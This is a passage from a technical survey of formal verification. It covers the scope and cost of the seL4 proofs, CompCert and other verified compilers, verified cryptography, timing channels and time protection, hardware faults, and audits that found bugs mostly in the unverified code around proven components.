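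The theorems apply to particular processors and settings. Two of the proofs in this table, for confidentiality on 64-bit Arm and for the real-time version on RISC-V, date from 2026.

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, as a hypervisor | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
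| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time version | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No | No |

A *hypervisor* is software that runs several operating systems on one machine and keeps them apart. The real-time version of seL4 can limit a program's share of the processor, e.g. to 2 microseconds in every 10. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) announced the machine-code proof for RISC-V, the first for any 64-bit processor. The full set of proofs for 32-bit Arm applies to a configuration without floating-point arithmetic, and only functional correctness has been proved for another board that has it. There are no security theorems for x86, which most servers use.

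None of the proofs covers a kernel running on several processor cores at once. Lewis (2024), in *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, added the footnote "only when running on a single core" to the slogan that seL4 is the world's most highly assured kernel. On one core, seL4 mostly keeps interrupts off while it works and checks for them only at a few chosen points, so hardly anything can change its data halfway through an operation. On two cores, kernel code running on one could change a list that kernel code on the other was reading. seL4 has a multicore version, but without proofs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a null-pointer error in this version that let programs crash the kernel on Arm when it also served as a hypervisor.

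The planned solution is a *multikernel*, which runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules its verification to finish in the third quarter of 2028. Until then, the owner of an ordinary multicore computer has to give up either the proofs or most of the machine's speed.

### What it cost

The original kernel had 8,700 lines of C and took Klein and colleagues 2.2 person-years to design and write. The proof took about 20 person-years. About nine of those went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. Including its libraries, the proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for each line of C.

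Use and testing found 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. Most were slips such as typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. Klein and colleagues thought a second kernel of this kind would need only six person-years of proof work. They compared the cost with an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for high-grade security certification, which would have come to $87 million for seL4 and included no proof of correctness.

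The team also recorded what later changes cost:

- A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to verify.
- Interrupts, memory maps and other large features took 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.
- A new kind of capability that the kernel deletes after one use changed less than 5% of the code. It took about a person-year to verify, 17% of the original effort, because it broke assumptions throughout the proof.

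By 2026 the proofs had grown to well over a million lines. Some researchers now use language models to write parts of them, as in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026).

Heiser says verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. By that rule, a kernel with a specification ten times as large as seL4's would take a hundred times the effort, or more than a thousand person-years at seL4's original rate. Splitting a system into modules reduces the effort, but the parts of a microkernel depend on one another too heavily to split. This growth in effort is a strong reason to keep the kernel small and prove other components separately.

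### Other verified kernels and hypervisors

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles tried to verify a version of Unix in the 1970s. They completed a fifth of the proofs in five person-years, and the simplifications they needed made the kernel about ten times slower. Modern proof tools removed that slowdown, and several groups have since verified kernels with aims different from seL4's.

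CertiKOS, from Yale University, is a concurrent kernel that runs on several cores at once and uses locks to protect shared data. Its proof covers the ways the cores' steps can interleave. Hyperkernel, from the University of Washington, is designed for automatic verification. Its designers removed unbounded loops from every system call so that a solver could check the whole kernel without a handwritten proof. This makes the interface more awkward. For example, a program that wants a free slot in a table has to find one itself, because a search by the kernel could take too many steps.

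Researchers at Columbia University built SeKVM by dividing KVM, the existing hypervisor in Linux, into a small core and a large remainder. They proved that the core protects each virtual machine's memory and registers even if an attacker controls the rest of Linux, although the attacker can still refuse to run the virtual machine. Amazon divides the software on its cloud servers in a similar way. Its Nitro Isolation Engine, a small component written in Rust, keeps customers' virtual machines apart, and Amazon's engineers use Isabelle to prove that it does. This guarantee may matter most to cloud customers, but it covers less of the system than a proof about an entire kernel.

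### Correct kernel, incorrect programs

seL4's theorems hold for any program on top of it, and for that reason they cannot show that a particular program is right. If a login service accepts every password, seL4 will deliver the wrong answer to exactly the programs entitled to receive it.

Proving something about an application requires a specification of the application and a second proof, which can build on the kernel's. The CertiKOS team proved that any program behaves the same on the real kernel as on the kernel's specification, so people can reason about a program without considering the kernel's code. But this does not verify any program, as *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) points out in its report on a proof of the teaching kernel xv6.

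Verified components can also fail when combined. One may send distances in metres while another expects feet, even though each meets its own specification. Anjana Rajan argues in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that local correctness does not make a whole system reliable. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, June Andronick, one of the leaders of the seL4 proofs, warns against the simpler mistakes of assuming that every download of seL4 is a verified kernel and that every system built on a verified kernel isolates its parts.

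The kernel can reduce the number of programs that have to be correct. If the signing service shares no memory with the web server and accepts only one kind of message from it, engineers can examine the service and its handling of that message without reading the web server's code. LionsOS, an operating system that Heiser's group builds on seL4, divides drivers and services into modules, most of them under 500 lines. Its driver for one Ethernet controller has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775. Heiser reports that verifying such modules with automatic provers looks feasible in early experiments. Where no small driver exists, LionsOS runs the unverified Linux driver inside a virtual machine and relies on seL4 and an IOMMU to contain it.

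## Extending proofs to compiled code and hardware timing

A compiler can undo a proof about C code even if the compiler has no bugs. C leaves some operations undefined, including an addition of signed integers that overflows, and compilers may assume that undefined operations never happen. Suppose a programmer tries to catch an overflow like this:

```c
if (x + 100 < x) return ERROR;
```

An optimising compiler that assumes `x + 100` never overflows may delete a line that tests for overflow, because the test would never succeed. A safety proof that assumes large numbers wrap around would then rely on a check that the compiler had removed.

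There are two ways to deal with errors in the compiler itself. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) describes a compiler with its own machine-checked proof, so that safety properties proved about source code also hold for the executable. The alternative is to keep an ordinary compiler and check each program it produces.

### Proving a compiler once

A toy compiler shows how such a proof works. Its source language has only integers and addition. Its target is a machine with a stack of numbers and two instructions: "push *n*" puts *n* on top, and "add" replaces the top two numbers with their sum. The compiler has two rules:

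- compile(*n*) = push *n*
- compile(*a* + *b*) = compile(*a*); compile(*b*); add

It turns 2 + 3 into "push 2; push 3; add". The goal is to show that the compiled code for any expression *e*, run on an empty stack, leaves just the value of *e*. A direct proof fails for *a* + *b*, because the stack already contains the value of *a* when the code for *b* starts. The proof therefore needs a stronger statement, for every expression *e* and every stack *s*:

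run(compile(*e*), *s*) = value(*e*) :: *s*

Here *v* :: *s* is the stack *s* with *v* on top. The statement is obvious for a single number. For *a* + *b*, assume it holds for *a* and *b*. The code for *a* then leaves value(*a*) :: *s*, the code for *b* leaves value(*b*) :: value(*a*) :: *s*, and "add" leaves the sum on top of *s*. According to CompCert's *Context and motivations*, the first published compiler proof, in 1967, covered a translation of this kind, and researchers first checked a compiler proof by machine in 1972.

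CompCert, which Leroy and his colleagues developed in Rocq, is a compiler for almost all of C. It translates a program through a chain of intermediate languages, and each translation has its own proof. Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, listed nine languages between C and assembly code and put the effort at 50,000 lines of Rocq and four person-years.

Together these proofs establish *semantic preservation*. A behaviour of a program is the sequence of its inputs and outputs, together with whether it finishes, runs forever or goes wrong by doing something undefined. Let *B*(*P*) be the set of possible behaviours of a program *P*. If CompCert turns the source program *S* into the target program *T* without reporting an error, and no behaviour in *B*(*S*) goes wrong, then

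*B*(*T*) ⊆ *B*(*S*).

The target may have fewer behaviours because C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order of evaluating a function's arguments. If *S* can go wrong, the theorem does not cover what happens after the error, so programmers still have to prove that their source code avoids undefined operations.

The theorem also concerns only inputs and outputs. Suppose a function overwrites a secret key with zeros just before it returns. Nothing reads those zeros afterwards, so a compiler can delete the writes without changing any output. Semantic preservation permits this deletion, which leaves the key in memory.

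CompCert still depends on some unverified tools. An ordinary OCaml compiler produces its executable, and an ordinary assembler and linker finish each program it compiles. CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of the functional language ML, removes most of this dependence. Its developers ran the compiler on its own source code inside a proof assistant, which produced the compiler's machine code and a theorem about that code. Blazy (2025) lists both compilers in a short selection of verified ones. However, CakeML programs need a garbage collector, and the theorem allows a program to stop early if it runs out of memory, so the language does not suit a kernel like seL4.

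### Checking each compiled program

Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe the automatic proof that seL4's machine code matches its C code. It uses *translation validation*, which checks one compiled program at a time. For each function, the method works roughly as follows:

1. A tool uses a formal model of the processor to work out what each machine instruction does to registers and memory, and combines the results into a graph of the function.
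2. Another tool turns the C function, as the Isabelle proof interprets it, into a graph of the same kind.
3. A search program finds points where the two graphs correspond, which matters most for loops.
4. Automatic solvers look for an input on which the graphs give different results. If they prove that none exists, the functions agree.

The solvers may fail even when GCC has compiled the kernel correctly, and the developers must repeat the check whenever they change the kernel or the compiler. CompCert avoids this repeated checking, but GCC optimises more aggressively and usually produces faster code.

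The methods also combine well. CompCert's register allocator, which decides which values the processor keeps in its registers, uses complicated heuristics. Leroy's team left it unverified and instead proved a small checker correct. If the checker accepts only correct allocations, a bad allocation can stop compilation but can't produce wrong code.

### Cryptographic code

Cryptographic routines are worth the effort of a proof because they are short, have exact mathematical specifications and are dangerous when wrong. Researchers at the French institute Inria and at Microsoft wrote the library HACL\* in F\*, a programming language with built-in support for proofs. For each routine they proved memory safety, functional correctness and *secret independence*, meaning the code never branches on a secret or uses one to choose a memory address. A tool then translates the F\* code into C. Firefox,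 the Linux kernel and Python all include code from HACL\*.

Fiat Cryptography, from MIT, generates the arithmetic that many of these routines need. A common encryption method calculates modulo the prime *p* = 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Such numbers are too large for a 64-bit register, so programs often split each one into five pieces:

*x* = *x*₀ + 2⁵¹*x*₁ + 2¹⁰²*x*₂ + 2¹⁵³*x*₃ + 2²⁰⁴*x*₄

In the product of *x* and *y*, the term *x*₁*y*₄ has the factor 2⁵¹ × 2²⁰⁴ = 2²⁵⁵, which equals 19 modulo *p*. The lowest piece of the product, before carrying, is therefore

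*x*₀*y*₀ + 19(*x*₁*y*₄ + *x*₂*y*₃ + *x*₃*y*₂ + *x*₄*y*₁).

Programmers used to work out such formulas by hand for each prime and each type of processor, and a forgotten carry could give a wrong answer for only a tiny fraction of inputs. Fiat Cryptography derives the code from the prime and proves in Rocq that the result is right and that no intermediate value overflows. If each piece is below 2⁵², for instance, the sum above is below 77 × 2¹⁰⁴, which fits in 128 bits. Google's BoringSSL, the cryptographic library in Chrome, uses code from Fiat Cryptography.

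Both projects produce C code that runs about as fast as good handwritten C, though the best handwritten assembly can be much faster. CryptOpt, a 2023 extension of Fiat Cryptography, narrows this gap with translation validation. It tries random variations of the assembly code, keeps the fastest, and uses a verified checker to confirm that this version computes the right function.

Compilation can also break secret independence. A C compiler may replace branch-free code with code that branches on a secret, and semantic preservation allows this because the outputs stay the same. Barthe and colleagues (2020) therefore proved separately that a modified CompCert preserves secret independence.

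### From a network packet to a processor

In *Integration Verification across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (2021), Andres Erbsen, Samuel Gruetter and colleagues at MIT proved a single theorem about a whole device, a lamp that people switch on and off over a network. The proof in Rocq has three parts:

- The lamp's program, including its driver for the network chip, meets its specification.
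- The compiler turns the program into RISC-V machine code that behaves the same way.
- The processor executes RISC-V instructions as the formal model of the instruction set requires.

The combined theorem describes only how the processor communicates with the network chip and the lamp. The processor starts both up and then repeats any of three actions: it receives a valid command and sets the lamp accordingly, receives an invalid packet and ignores it, or finds no packet. If an attacker could overflow a buffer and take over the processor, some other sequence of communications would be possible, so the theorem rules out the attack without mentioning buffers.

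Anyone who relies on this theorem has to trust the short specification, Rocq, the tools that turn the processor's design into a circuit, and the circuit itself. They don't have to trust the compiler. They don't have to trust the RISC-V model either, because the processor provably matches the same model that the software proof uses, including any mistakes in it.

Anyone who can send the lamp a packet can control it. In 2024 the MIT group verified a garage-door opener that accepts only messages authenticated with public-key cryptography, using arithmetic from Fiat Cryptography. Its theorem also bounds the program's memory use, but it stops at the machine code and does not cover the processor. Both devices run a single program without an operating system.

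seL4 still has a gap between the kernel and the programs above it. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, describes a proof about Microkit, a library that many seL4 programs use. The proof assumes that each system call does what the manual describes, and nobody has yet proved that seL4's abstract specification meets those descriptions. Calls that wait for another program are the hardest, because the proof has to account for everything the kernel may do in between. Sison's group has almost finished such proofs for a few calls.

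### Instruction sets in Sail

Most processors have no proof, so a software proof needs a model that matches real chips as closely as possible. Manufacturers traditionally describe instructions in manuals that run to thousands of pages. In Sail, a language developed mainly at the University of Cambridge, engineers write each instruction as a short program. Addition on RISC-V looks roughly like this:

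```
function execute ADD(rs2, rs1, rd) = {
    X(rd) = X(rs1) + X(rs2)
}
```

Tools generate an emulator and definitions for proof assistants such as Isabelle and Rocq from the same Sail description. Engineers can start an operating system on the emulator and run the tests that chip makers use, while researchers prove theorems about the same description. Sail's developers have modelled Arm, RISC-V and CHERI's version of MIPS, and derived the Arm model from Arm's internal specification. RISC-V International has adopted a Sail model as its formal reference.

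With these models, researchers can also directly prove machine code correct. The tool Islaris (2022) works out what each instruction does under the conditions in which it will run, which removes most of the detail of the full model. The user then completes the proof in Rocq, but still has to assume that the chip matches the model.

### How caches reveal secrets

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) anticipates software whose users have to trust only its specification and a proof checker. Those users would also have to trust the hardware, and instruction-set models omit its timing.

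Reading from main memory can take a hundred times as long as reading from the processor's cache. Programs that share a cache affect each other's speed, and Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, explain a typical way to exploit this:

1. A spy program fills the cache with its own data.
2. Another program runs, and its data displaces some of the spy's.
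3. The spy reads all its data again and measures the time. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the other program used.

If the other program looked up entry *k* of a table, where *k* is part of a secret key, the slow reads reveal something about *k*. In *Time Protection* (2018), Ge, Chothia and colleagues reproduced an attack on the encryption program GnuPG with the spy running on a different processor core. The spy could see when GnuPG called its squaring function. A long gap between calls meant a one in the secret key, and a short gap meant a zero.

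Secret-independent code like HACL\* avoids such leaks. But a malicious program that is supposed to keep a secret confined can deliberately use the cache to signal it, and in 2018 researchers showed that innocent programs can leak secrets through the cache too.

### Meltdown and Spectre

Spectre, the attack that weakened the case for isolating programs by types alone, exploits *speculative execution*. When a branch depends on a value that is slow to arrive, the processor predicts which way the branch will go and continues. The attacker trains the processor to predict that a bounds check will succeed, then supplies an out-of-bounds index. The processor reads a secret from beyond the end of an array and uses it to choose another address to read. This second read leaves a trace in the cache that lets the attacker work out the secret, even though the victim's code is correct.

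Meltdown exploited a different weakness, mainly in Intel's processors. An ordinary program could try to read the kernel's memory, and the processor would use the forbidden value for a few more instructions before it blocked the read. Those instructions could leave a trace in the cache that the program could read afterwards.

Neither attack contradicts a theorem about functional correctness. The processor restores its registers and memory to exactly what the instruction set prescribes, so a verified kernel still produces only the results its specification allows. The attacks also don't contradict seL4's confidentiality theorem, which excludes timing channels because, as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) notes, the verification has no concept of time. A user's password can therefore leak through a timing channel even though the theorem holds.

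### Time protection

Operating systems already keep programs out of each other's memory. Ge and colleagues proposed that they should also provide *time protection*, so that one security domain cannot affect how fast another runs. Their version of seL4 uses three techniques.

The kernel partitions large caches. A cache of size *S* with *w* slots for each position, on a machine with pages of size *P*, has *S*/(*wP*) regions, or "colours". A cache of 1,048,576 bytes with 16 slots and 4,096-byte pages has 16 colours. A page's physical address determines its colour, so the kernel can give each domain its own colours, and one domain's data never displaces another's from the cache.

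It resets hardware that it cannot divide, such as the smallest caches and the branch predictor, whenever the processor switches to another domain. It also pads each switch to a fixed length of time. Without padding, a program could signal to another domain by changing a lot of cached data, which would lengthen the switch because the processor has to write that data back to memory.

The kernel's code needs protection too. When two programs shared a kernel, one could signal to the other at 395 bits per second through its choice of system calls. Ge and colleagues closed this channel by giving each domain its own copy of the kernel.

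They tested other channels on an Intel processor. The figures are in thousandths of a bit per observation, and the last column shows how much could be sampling error.

| Hardware | Unprotected | Protected | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cache of memory-map entries | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| Branch target predictor | 1,500 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |

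The second-level cache still leaked, probably because of the prefetcher, a circuit that predicts which data a program will need and loads it early. Intel provided no way to reset the prefetcher.

The protection added little overhead. A padded switch took 58.8 microseconds, about 0.6% of a 10-millisecond time slice. Most of the benchmark programs ran less than 2% slower with half the cache. When benchmarks ran beside an attacking program, full protection made them anywhere from 5.5% slower to 5.8% faster. Some ran faster because the attacker could no longer displace their cached data. Messages between programs took 13 to 15% longer on Arm, with almost no change on Intel.

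Time protection works only between domains. It would stop a Spectre attack from passing a secret from one domain to another, but it wouldn't stop a malicious web page from using Spectre to read other data in its own domain. In a Meltdown attack, the program that leaves the trace also reads it, so time protection doesn't help. Vendors dealt with Meltdown by removing most of the kernel from the memory maps of running programs and by correcting later processors. Time protection also assumes that domains do not run at the same time on different cores, where they could signal to each other by slowing down their shared connection to memory.

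### Hardware support and the unfinished proof

Sison reports that the x86 and Arm processors his group studied cannot reset all the necessary hardware, so some timing channels cannot be closed. Researchers at ETH Zürich therefore added an instruction called fence.t to an open-source RISC-V processor. It resets all state on the core that the instruction set does not define, then waits until a fixed time has passed. According to Buckley and colleagues, fence.t closed every known timing channel on that core, required 0.4% more silicon, and took no longer than clearing the first-level data cache. Sison's group now uses a RISC-V platform that also has a cache with adjustable partitions that the kernel can clear separately.

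A proof of time protection cannot follow every memory access, because manufacturers don't disclose exactly how their processors order accesses or choose which data to evict. Buckley and colleagues instead use a set of *touched addresses*, which contains every address a domain might use during its turn. If this set lies inside the domain's own partition, no order of accesses can affect another domain's partition. Resets and padding close the remaining timing channels. They proved in Isabelle that any kernel that meets this condition and a few others is free of these channels on hardware that resets and pads as required.

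Work on the proof also exposed a mistake in the original design. Ge and colleagues had tried to put shared kernel data into a predictable state by loading it into the cache at every switch. Buckley and colleagues found that ordinary reads cannot guarantee this unless the manufacturer discloses the cache's eviction rules.

Showing that seL4 itself meets the condition has been harder. In the first attempt, the specification recorded touched addresses as the kernel ran. This broke many existing proofs, which relied on certain operations changing nothing, because those operations now changed the record. In *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) counts more than 685 proofs still broken after his group had repaired others. The group now fixes each domain's set of addresses in advance and tries to prove the invariant that no reference to a kernel object points outside that set.

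In Sison's slides from July 2026, the proof of this invariant for seL4's abstract specification and its extension to the C code were both still in progress, so nobody had yet proved time protection for seL4, even for the specification. The planned theorem covers only one core and domains that never communicate. If one domain may send data to another, the receiver can signal back by reading a shared buffer, because its reads change the cache's contents. The kernel can prevent this by copying the data between separate buffers, which added 19 to 34% per page in one of the group's evaluations.

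### Faults that no software model includes

Every proof in this section assumes that memory keeps what a program stores there. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that reading one row of a memory chip repeatedly in quick succession can flip bits in neighbouring rows. They flipped bits in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. The effect became known as Rowhammer, and a year later Google researchers used it to change a memory map and take control of a Linux computer. seL4 keeps its capabilities in ordinary memory, so a flipped bit could in principle give a program access that the kernel never granted. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits and detects many others, but researchers have produced combinations of flips that it misses.

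An attacker with physical access to the machine has more options. A brief drop in voltage can make a processor skip an instruction, such as the one that rejects unsigned software. Power consumption, radio emissions and even sound can reveal a key. Buckley and colleagues leave these physical channels out of their work because they generally require access or proximity to the machine. But the Hertzbleed attack of 2022 exploited power differences remotely. Processors changed their speed according to how much power they used, so an attacker could detect those differences by measuring time, even with secret-independent code.

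Some chips are faulty. Google engineers reported in 2021 that a few cores in every several thousand machines occasionally calculated wrong results without any warning. A factory could also alter a chip on purpose. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan built a processor with a tiny hidden circuit that collected electric charge whenever a program repeated an unusual sequence of instructions. Once the circuit held enough charge, it switched the program into privileged mode. Ordinary tests would almost certainly not trigger such a circuit, and a proof about the processor's design would not reveal it, because the factory can add it after the design is finished.

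## What attack tests and error hunts have found

Rowhammer and hidden circuits undermine the hardware that a proof relies on. Many other faults are in the unverified code around the proven code or in the specification itself. Several groups have searched verified and clean-slate systems for such faults, and the location of each fault is usually more informative than the number found.

### Random programs against C compilers

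Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Nobody knows in advance what a random program should print, so the team compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. Every program ends by printing a checksum of its variables. If two compilers' versions print the same checksum and a third prints a different one, the third compiler is probably wrong. This comparison works only if the C standard gives the program one meaning. Csmith must therefore avoid 191 kinds of undefined behavior, such as signed overflow, and keep the result independent of 52 choices that the standard leaves to the compiler.

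In three years the team reported more than 325 new errors to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently compiled others incorrectly. The version of GCC in one Ubuntu release miscompiled a comparison of 1 with 255, so the resulting code treated 1 as larger.

CompCert was one of the 11. Six errors in its front end, which had no proof at the time, produced wrong code. One of them made the test −1 ≤ 1 fail, because the compiler treated a signed comparison as unsigned. In response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to conversions of this kind. Two further errors came from the assumption that the assembler would reject offsets too large for their 16-bit field. CompCert's formal model of the processor set no limit on the offset, so the compiler produced instructions with offsets that were too large, and the assembler did reject them.

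Yang and colleagues ran Csmith for about six years of processor time and found no wrong-code errors in CompCert's verified optimisation passes. The corresponding part of GCC and LLVM accounted for 124 of the 281 errors reported in those two compilers, so Csmith was able to find faults in this kind of code. It did not generate floating-point numbers, strings or recursive functions, so the result does not cover them. John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later ran a million random programs through each of two newer versions of CompCert and again found no errors. In the second run he found none in GCC or Clang (LLVM's C compiler) either, so by then the test no longer distinguished the verified compiler from the others.

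### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, which have to stay consistent even when machines crash and the network loses messages. The protocols for this are notoriously hard to implement. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for errors in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, made network and disk operations misbehave on purpose, and checked whether errors known from unverified systems occurred here too. They found 16 errors:

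| Location of the fault | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code and libraries that connect the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi did not mark where a client's text ended, so a client could hide a second command inside the first |
| Verification tools | 3 | A signal from the operating system could lead IronFleet's tools to accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a Chapar example tested the wrong variable and therefore always succeeded |

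None of the 16 errors was in a protocol, although the team looked specifically for protocol errors and mature unverified systems have many of them. The faulty connecting code was a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of the trusted computing base. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three systems and no errors in the first row.

One of the 11 did appear in code that Rocq had generated from a verified function. The function ran out of stack memory when one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others. The proof did not cover memory use, so it in effect assumed an unlimited stack.

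Fonseca and colleagues are cautious about generalising from these results because they studied three research prototypes and cannot know how many errors they missed.

### Attacks on experimental processors

After SAFE and CHERI, DARPA started the SSITH programme to develop processors that resist software attacks. From July to October 2020, it offered rewards to outsiders who could break them. Synack's *How I hacked my way to the top*, by a participant, names the four designs. Lockheed Martin added a second processor to watch for unusual behaviour, MIT's Sanctum ran programs in an isolated enclave, the University of Michigan entered a chip called Morpheus, and the fourth was CHERI.

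The test machines ran on reconfigurable chips in Amazon's cloud and came with deliberately flawed programs that an attacker could have exploited on an unprotected processor. According to DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021), more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours and found ten vulnerabilities, seven of them critical. Few of the reports used the planted flaws. Most came from another DARPA challenge, in which researchers were asked to write their own vulnerable programs and exploit them in ways the processors were supposed to prevent. Most of the critical vulnerabilities arose from interactions between the hardware, its firmware and the operating system. This resembles Fonseca's result, since one layer probably relied on something that another did not guarantee. The teams fixed four vulnerabilities during the contest, or three according to DARPA's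 contest website.

CHERI has since been tested against a flaw that nobody planted, the 17-year-old FreeBSD error that Claude Mythos Preview found. CheriBSD contains the same error. CHERI Alliance's *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* reports that a Cambridge researcher tried the first step of the attack, the buffer overflow, and that CHERI's memory protection worked. The alliance promotes CHERI, but the reported result is what the bounds check should produce.

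Nobody found a vulnerability in Morpheus during the bounty. Todd Austin, whose team designed it, said that the chip had proven itself, according to *"Unhackable" MORPHEUS Chip Passes Its First Public Test, DARPA's FETT Bug Bounty*. How much this shows depends on how hard people tried. Suppose a chip has one exploitable flaw and each attacker independently has a probability *p* of finding it. The probability that all *n* attackers miss it is

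(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1%, 20 attackers will all miss the flaw 82% of the time, and 580 attackers only 0.3% of the time. The second figure understates the chance that the bounty missed a flaw. The 580 people were split across four designs, many of them probably used similar methods, and they spent about 22 hours each on average, some of it learning an unfamiliar machine. An intelligence service could spend years on a chip that protected something valuable. Most clean-slate systems have had much less attention than these four, because hardly anyone uses them and criminals have little reason to study them. Their lack of known breaches is therefore weak evidence that they are secure.

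### Errors in verified software in 2025 and 2026

A search that finds no faults in proved code is stronger evidence if it finds faults in the unproved code beside it, because that shows the searchers were competent. Anthropic's audit of seL4 had this outcome. The announcement of seL4 17.0.0 thanks the company for reporting several security problems and says the improvements are in parts of the kernel that the proofs don't cover. An earlier release fixed a flaw that let programs crash the kernel on x86 machines with hardware support for virtual machines (seL4, 2025). The flaw had existed since version 4.0.0, in a configuration without proofs.

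*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reviews nine years of HACL\*, a cryptographic library with 245,000 lines of verified F\* code. Twice, the developers found that a specification was wrong and had to change the code and proofs. More often, users found errors in the roughly 1,800 lines of unverified C that support the generated code, such as mistakes in handling the byte order of different processors.

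Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, also develops libcrux, a younger library in Rust that includes ML-KEM, a key-exchange standard meant to withstand quantum computers. He wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Symbolic Software, an auditing firm already in a public quarrel with Cryspen, responded by reporting three. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a preprint from the same firm, lists 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs, and attributes nine to unverified code and four to specifications or proofs.

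The more dangerous errors were in unverified code. A 32-bit message counter in hpke-rs could return to zero, and the library would then encrypt new messages by reusing numbers meant to be used only once. An attacker could then read or forge messages, depending on the cipher. Another error caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. A security advisory, GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the faults that Cryspen fixed.

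One of the specification errors is small enough to work through. ML-KEM compresses numbers by rounding them and later expands them again. With *q* = 3,329, the standard expands a *d*-bit number *y* to

⌊(*qy* + 2^(*d*−1)) / 2^*d*⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) reports that the specification in libcrux added 1,664 instead of 2^(*d*−1). That is the right constant for compression, and someone had apparently copied it. For *d* = 4 and *y* = 0, the standard gives 0 and the specification gives 104. (Symbolic Software claims that the formulas disagree on every input, which is a slight exaggeration, because for *d* = 11 both turn 0 into 0.) The program that people actually run used the correct constant, so the error harmed nobody.

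Another of the three was a false lemma that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, fit into a single bit. F\* would have rejected it, but the project's build system skipped slow proofs by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that included them. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed the module as fully verified. Nobody had checked the proof, which is a failure of project management more than of formal verification. Symbolic Software (2026) later reported another wrong specification and two violations of the standard in the running code for ML-DSA, a signature scheme. Cryspen fixed the two violations in March. Kobeissi also argues, in *Verification Facade* (2026), that the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code into F\* can distort it. If so, a proof could be valid for the translation but not for the program.

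In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes took lean-zip, a compression library with proofs in Lean, removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, and told a Claude agent to attack it. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with more than 105 million executions. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it crashed the program through the archive reader, which had no proofs. The crash came from a 156-byte file that listed the size of its contents as several exabytes.

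The most serious bug the agent found was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code on which every Lean program depends. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, and the program may then read far more than 23 bytes into that space. The proofs assumed that the runtime was correct. A careless precondition for the allocator in the seL4 example would have allowed the same mistake.

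Proof checkers can be faulty too. Lean (2026) describes an error, fixed on 22 July 2026, that let a malicious program get a proof of a false statement past Lean's core checker. Every other statement follows from a false one. Malicious programs could already get around the checker in simpler ways, but a second error, fixed six days later, also worked against the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have that error but had a different one, and a single proof could exploit both. In September, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploited a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code in one text operation. This works only in proofs that explicitly rely on the compiler, and Lean lists this reliance when a user asks for a theorem's assumptions. Engineers are unlikely to produce such proofs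 by accident, so these errors mainly threaten people who accept proofs from strangers.

### What the specification forgot

An attacker doesn't have to refute a theorem. It is enough to find something that the theorem leaves out. Suppose an engineer specifies a sorting function by requiring that, for every input list *x*, the output *y* is in order:

*y*₁ ≤ *y*₂ ≤ … ≤ *y*ₙ.

The following program meets this specification, because an empty list has no elements out of order:

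```
sort(x) = []
```

A proof assistant will accept the proof. But if a server uses this function to sort its list of revoked keys before searching it, the sorted list will be empty, so the server will find no revoked keys and admit anyone who has stolen one.

Requiring the output to be as long as the input is not enough, because the program could then return a list of zeros. If every element of the output must also occur in the input, the program could still turn [3, 1, 2] into [1, 1, 1]. The engineer needs a second condition, that each value occurs equally often in both lists:

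count(*v*, *y*) = count(*v*, *x*) for every value *v*.

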